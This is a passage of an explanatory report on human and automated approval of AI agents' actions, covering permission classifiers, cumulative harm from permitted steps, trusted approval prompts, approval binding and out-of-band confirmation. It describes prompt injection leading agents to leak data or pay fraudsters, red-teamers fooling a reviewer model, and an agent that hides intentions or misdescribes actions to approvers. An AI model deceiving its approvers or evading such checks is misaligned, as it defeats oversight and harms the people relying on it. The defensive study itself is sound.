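Software that automatically sorts tools into categories adds errors of its own. Yan built a system that uses a language model to sort tools by their names and descriptions. When the rule for a category was "never", the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending the model's least confident answers to the user cut the share of missed tools to 11%, but 7% of the other tools then got an unnecessary prompt or block. The model was confidently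 wrong about the tools it still missed. Yan tested only honest descriptions, but an attacker who publishes a tool can describe it as harmless.

An approval system can send anything uncertain to a person, as Yan's does when a rule is missing or the model gives an invalid answer. Each uncertain case uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so this safeguard works only if such cases are rare. Someone also has to regularly check the actions that ran without review, because a mistake in the allow tier produces no prompt that could reveal it.

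### Harm made of permitted steps

An agent can do serious damage without taking a forbidden step. Suppose a company lets its agent pay invoices under $500 without asking, and a compromised agent makes 40 payments of $490, for a total loss of $19,600. By the earlier calculation, each approval prompt is worth about 7 cents, so the rule would allow all 40 payments without approval.

The mistake is in L. If one cause, such as a planted instruction, can make every payment bad, L should be the total the agent could lose under that permission before somebody notices. With L at $19,600, a single prompt when the payments begin to add up is worth about $2.67. A limit on the weekly total is better still. A $2,000 limit would stop the agent after four payments.

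Huang and Zhou recommend this kind of containment for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", with nested limits that range from the sandbox and network restrictions to caps on requests and spending. But an agent that may read the customer list and edit a document shared with a supplier can leak the list in two permitted steps without exceeding a cap. A reviewer with the session's history has some chance of connecting the two steps. Anthropic's classifier is designed to treat a chain of commands as a single action and to judge a script by what it will do when it runs. Codex's reviewer never receives steps that stay inside the sandbox, so that sandbox has to be tight enough to make combinations of them harmless.

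### Checkers that can be fooled

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attack that works on the agent may also work on the guard. They add that some decisions depend on facts the user never mentioned, which no model, however capable, can supply. The first worry is real. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

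People are also easy to fool, as the earlier experiments showed, and in Anthropic's study they let through far more dangerous commands than the classifier did. So the objection isn't a good reason to send the whole middle tier back to a person, though it is a better reason to doubt that the classifier's average performance will last. Tired reviewers miss different things on different days, but a classifier is the same for every user, so an attacker who finds one request that gets past it can try that request on all of them until the company fixes the flaw.

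It therefore matters whether a classifier or a rule in ordinary software blocks the most serious actions. Anthropic has "hard denies" for sending code or secrets outside, which the classifier is designed never to approve. But the classifier still has to identify an action as a leak, and in the earlier test it missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks. If the agent has no password for the production database, or the bank rejects transfers to accounts the company hasn't registered, the protection doesn't depend on identifying a harmful action.

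## Showing the real action and confirming it through a separate channel

However well a company sorts its agents' actions, a few, such as making a large payment or permanently deleting shared files, will still need a person's approval. That person can only judge what the approval prompt shows.

### How much a fuller prompt helps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests four versions of an approval prompt in cases where harm builds up over several steps. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

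The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four versions. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The first group saw a short description of the action. The second also saw its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third saw those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps in time order. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but arranged around the consequence, with one sentence stating what the action would do given the earlier steps and links to the steps that led to that consequence.

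| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People who saw fuller prompts refused more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones, so part of the drop in unsafe approvals is just caution. But by the bell-curve model, they were also better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, with sensitivity rising from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the arranged version.

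Most of the gain came from adding facts. The last two rows test the arrangement alone, and the evidence that it reduces unsafe approvals is weak. After adjustment, the arranged version led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The arranged version saved people about five seconds per decision. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, for which both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

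The arranged prompt took twice as long to judge as the short description, so it isn't worth showing for every request. Under the earlier assumptions (1 dangerous request in 1,000, reviewer time worth $60 an hour, and 12 minutes lost per needless refusal), it would cost about 98 cents more per request. That is worthwhile only if the action could cause a loss of more than about $3,200. The real threshold is probably higher, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people miss a larger share of dangerous requests when they are rare.

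The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequence. A working product has to generate these statements, and the researchers tested their own software for this separately. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions, reported missing evidence for six and missed seven. When the software blocked whatever it flagged or couldn't assess, without asking anyone, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs of one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. These results support the researchers' recommendation to let the software handle clear cases and ask a person only about those where it lacks evidence. However, when its records were incomplete, the software caught only 64% of the violations that build up over several steps, down from 86%.

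### Prompts that the agent doesn't write

A well-organized approval prompt helps only if it is accurate, and researchers have shown that the text can misdescribe what will run. The remedy is to stop relying on the agent to describe its own action.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) sets out four requirements. Trusted software outside the agent must build the approval prompt from the action itself. The prompt must include the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether the action permanently destroys something. The agent must be unable to alter or answer the prompt. The software must run only the action the person approved. The agent can still give its reasons, but the software labels them as untrusted. Weng borrows the idea from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that display a payment on their own screen before signing it.

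Shell commands are much harder to describe than payments. Weng built a prototype that analyses commands, writes the prompt and checks that the approved command is the one that runs. It assumes the other protections are in place, including a display the agent can't tamper with. In a test on 1,330 documented misuses of ordinary Unix programs and 28,798 normal commands, the prototype passed 10.0% of the misuses as harmless, all of them through programs on its trusted list. It labelled 87.0% of the normal commands as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program wasn't on the list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed misuses.

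The label "impossible to inspect" is also a poor warning. By Weng's counts it appeared on about 60% of the misuses, so a reviewer would see it more often on normal commands than on dangerous ones and would soon learn to ignore it. Warnings that named a specific danger did better, appearing on 30% of the misuses and, by subtraction, on about 9% of the normal commands. The 87% probably overstates the burden on a working developer, because a catalogue gives rare programs as much space as common ones and most people run the same few dozen commands all day.

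Trusted descriptions work better for emails and payments, which a few facts can sum up. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested 15 current language models as approvers. In one test, the user had asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent had added a second recipient without mentioning it in its description. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description, but all refused when trusted software displayed the actual recipients. Across all tests, the models' catch rate rose from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, which the researchers attribute mostly to placeholder text in their test material. A model reads every field every time, so a tired person would probably gain less from such a display.

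*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a confirmation that appears in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't change it. "Deny" is the most prominent button. The confirmation also shows where each detail came from, so the user can see if the page supplied a recipient the user never named. This would help with a fraudulent invoice, where the account number looks ordinary but comes from an unusual source.

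### Tying the approval to one exact action

Approval binding ties an approval to the exact action shown, so that a changed action needs a new approval. The usual method is a digest, a short code that software calculates from the action's full details. If anyone changes an amount or a recipient, the digest changes and the old approval no longer matches.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and could measure in eight whether the system ensured that only the approved action ran. In four of those eight, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved. Wang and colleagues note that some toolkits let reviewers edit an action before approving it. In that case, the approval has to cover the edited version.

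Someone also has to decide what counts as part of the action. An approval tied to the text `npm test` stays valid even if somebody changes the script that the command runs. Lecture slides from UT Austin give a more complete example, in which an agent asks to publish a make-up quiz. The approver sees the students, opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, and the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. If the agent replaced a question after approval, the digest would no longer match.

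*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, saves the full request, sends it to the designated approver and lets the agent do other work in the meantime. After approval, it runs exactly what it saved. This prevents changes to the request, but circumstances may change before the action runs and make it wrong. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore treats an approval as permission to run one action once, which lapses if the relevant circumstances change. For example, approval of an invoice lapses if the company then blocks the supplier.

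### Following a $40,000 payment

Suppose a finance operator asks an agent to pay a supplier's $40,000 invoice, and the company uses a gateway like the one Kodathala and colleagues built. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, and only the gateway has the bank credentials.

The agent sends the gateway a payment request with an amount, a payee and a receiving account. The gateway's rules require a person's approval for a payment this large, so it stores the request and calculates its digest. It then sends the details to the operator's phone with a time limit. Approval through a channel the agent doesn't control is called out-of-band confirmation.

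The phone displays $40,000, the supplier's name and the receiving account. In a good design it also shows that the company has never paid this account before. The gateway takes all of this from the stored request and the company's records. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

The operator compares the details with the invoice and approves by unlocking a passkey, a secret key stored on the phone. The phone uses the key to sign a code that includes the digest. The gateway checks that the signature is genuine, the approval is unused, and the time limit has not passed. It should also confirm that the supplier is still in good standing. It sends the stored payment to the bank only after these checks pass. If the agent later asks to pay $41,000, or the same amount to another account, the operator gets a new request.

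The signature also leaves a record that outsiders can check. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a common format in which each record contains a named approver, one exact action, a one-time code and a period of validity. The format is an individual proposal, not an agreed standard, and Schrock works at a company that promotes it.

Under the web standard for passkeys, the phone signs the code without displaying it, so the operator relies on the page that shows the payment. If that page showed false details, the operator could sign for a different payment from the one on the screen.

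In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, confirming on a phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. Most of the protection came from binding and from showing the user the real action. The phone should matter more if an attacker controls the whole computer, because a prompt on that computer can then no longer be trusted. For a developer approving commands in a sandbox, a trusted prompt on the same screen is probably enough.

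### CIBA, dynamic linking and number matching

Banks and login services worked on the same problem before AI agents existed. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies one result, known as CIBA, for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. CIBA lets a service start a request on one device and get the user's consent on another. The specification's examples include a bank teller confirming a customer's identity and a shopper using a phone to authorise a payment at a till.

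In the payment example, the gateway would send a request to an identity provider, the service that verifies the operator's identity. The provider immediately returns a request number and an expiry time (two minutes in the specification's example) and contacts the operator's phone. The gateway then either checks repeatedly for the result or waits for a notification. If the operator agrees, the gateway receives a token, a pass that allows the next step. If the operator refuses or time runs out, the gateway receives an error, and an expired request can't be reactivated.

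CIBA also has an optional "binding message", a short text or code that both devices display so the user can check that they are showing the same transaction. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes this message mandatory in its version of CIBA for one-off sharing of personal details. When an agent makes the request, a matching code confirms only that the prompt on the phone belongs to that request. The code would still match if a planted instruction had prompted the agent to make it. The basic standard has no fields for an amount or a payee, so a company would need an extension to let users approve one exact payment.

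EU law requires payment providers to make payers aware of the amount and the payee for many payments. This rule, known as dynamic linking, appears in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017). Strong customer authentication means that payers prove their identity with at least two independent things, such as a password and a phone. Under dynamic linking, the code that authorises the payment must also be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates it. The Commission added the rule because remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud. Providers apply it together with other security measures, so a fall in fraud alone wouldn't show how much dynamic linking contributed.

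The rule has a gap for agents that pay many invoices at once. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the text has no requirement for how much each payee gets. A company that lets an agent prepare batches should have the approval cover each payee's amount.

Dynamic linking also doesn't protect a payer who agrees to the wrong payee. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, notes that the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and that an account number is one option. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers. If a fraudulent invoice gives a new account number and the operator approves it, the code is valid for the fraudster's account.

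Checking whether the account belongs to the named payee would fill part of this gap. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), providers in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025. A new EU regulation would extend it to all credit transfers, probably from mid-2029. As of early December 2026, the regulation still needed a final vote in the European Parliament, provisionally due on 14 December.

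Number matching protects people from login requests they didn't start. The login screen displays a number, and the person has to type it into an app on their phone. Someone who didn't start the login won't see the number. In the earlier calculation for the Uber breach, 50 requests succeeded about 64% of the time. If the contractor also had to guess a two-digit number, the success rate would fall to about 1%. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that nobody tells the contractor the number.

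Number matching helps less with approving agents' actions, because the suspicious request comes from the user's own agent. The number would appear on the user's screen whether the agent was following the user's instruction or a planted one. Typing it forces a pause and stops users from approving by reflex, but it provides no information about the action.

### A second person, a delay and a phone call

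Some companies require two people to approve large payments, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a similar requirement for remote biometric identification. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and their errors are independent, two reviewers together catch 1 − 0.864 × 0.864, or 25.4%. Under the same assumptions, catching 90% would take 16 reviewers.

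Two reviewers who both rely on the agent's account catch fewer dangerous actions than two whose mistakes are independent. Suppose the account convinces everybody in 80% of dangerous cases, and each reviewer independently catches 68% of the rest. Each reviewer then catches 13.6% of all dangerous cases, but the pair catches only 18%.

Improving what one person sees may be a better use of time than adding a second reviewer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one person with the fuller, arranged prompt caught 76% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of legitimate ones in about 33 seconds. If their judgements were independent, two people with the short description would have caught about 70% and refused 16% in about the same total time. The comparison is rough, but it favours the fuller prompt even though assuming independence is generous to the two-person check.

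The two approvers of the $40,000 payment could instead use different sources. One could compare the invoice with the purchase order while the other phones the supplier to confirm the account. The caller has to take the number from the company's own records, because a fraudulent invoice may list the fraudster's own number. The agent shouldn't be able to edit those records.

Such a call is cheap for the amount at stake. If 1 in 20 requests to use a new account were fraudulent, as assumed in the earlier invoice example, the expected loss on the payment would be $2,000. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of frauds would prevent $272 of that loss. A ten-minute call by an employee paid $60 an hour costs $10, and if it exposed nine frauds in ten, it would prevent $1,800. Even if only 1 request in 1,000 were fraudulent, the call would prevent an expected loss of $36.

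A delay gives people time to learn something new. Suppose the company holds first payments to any new account for a day and tells its usual contact at the supplier about the change. If the supplier never changed its account, it has a day to object. A fixed waiting period also makes it pointless to rush the operator. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*, the coming EU rules will require payment providers to be able to delay suspicious transactions. But if nobody investigates the payment during the delay, the fraudster gets the money a day later and honest suppliers have to wait too. The software should repeat its checks when the delay ends, since the approval may be out of date by then.

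### Limits of a separate channel

A separate channel can prove who approved what, but not that the decision was sound. If the operator approves a payment to a fraudster's account, every step works as designed and the signature is genuine. Kodathala and colleagues note that the signature shows that the operator's phone signed the digest, but it shows that the operator saw the payment only if the page displayed it accurately. An approval step also can't stop an action that the company's rules allow without approval.

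An attacker can flood a separate channel with requests too, as happened in the Uber breach. CIBA has an optional defence, a secret code that the service must get from the user before it can send anything to the phone. This works for logins, where the user is present at the start, but it suits agents badly because an unattended agent would have to wait for its user each time. If the user typed the code into the agent's own chat, the agent would also see it.

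Limits on requests are more practical. In the Uber calculation, locking the requester out after three refusals would cut the chance of a mistaken approval from 64% to about 6%. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway has a similar lock, limits how fast requests can arrive and how many can wait at once, and merges duplicates. Floods of requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The approvers were simulated, so these rates depend on how the researchers modelled fatigue, and real people could do better or worse. None of the seven agent systems in which the researchers could measure flooding limited it within a run.

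Moving the decision to a phone can also separate people from the information they need to judge it. An operator at a desk can open the purchase order, but the same operator on a train has a small screen and a countdown. The formality of the process may also reassure people. HAT-Lab's participants often reported more trust in AI after a warning they had failed to act on, and someone who has just unlocked a passkey to approve a payment may similarly feel that the system has checked it.

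A signed record changes who bears the blame when a payment goes wrong. Without one, a company may be unable to tell whether the operator approved the fraudulent account or the agent changed it afterwards. But signing also makes the operator personally responsible for the loss, even if the agent deceived them. This is fairer if the record also preserves what was on the screen, including the agent's explanation and anything the software failed to flag.
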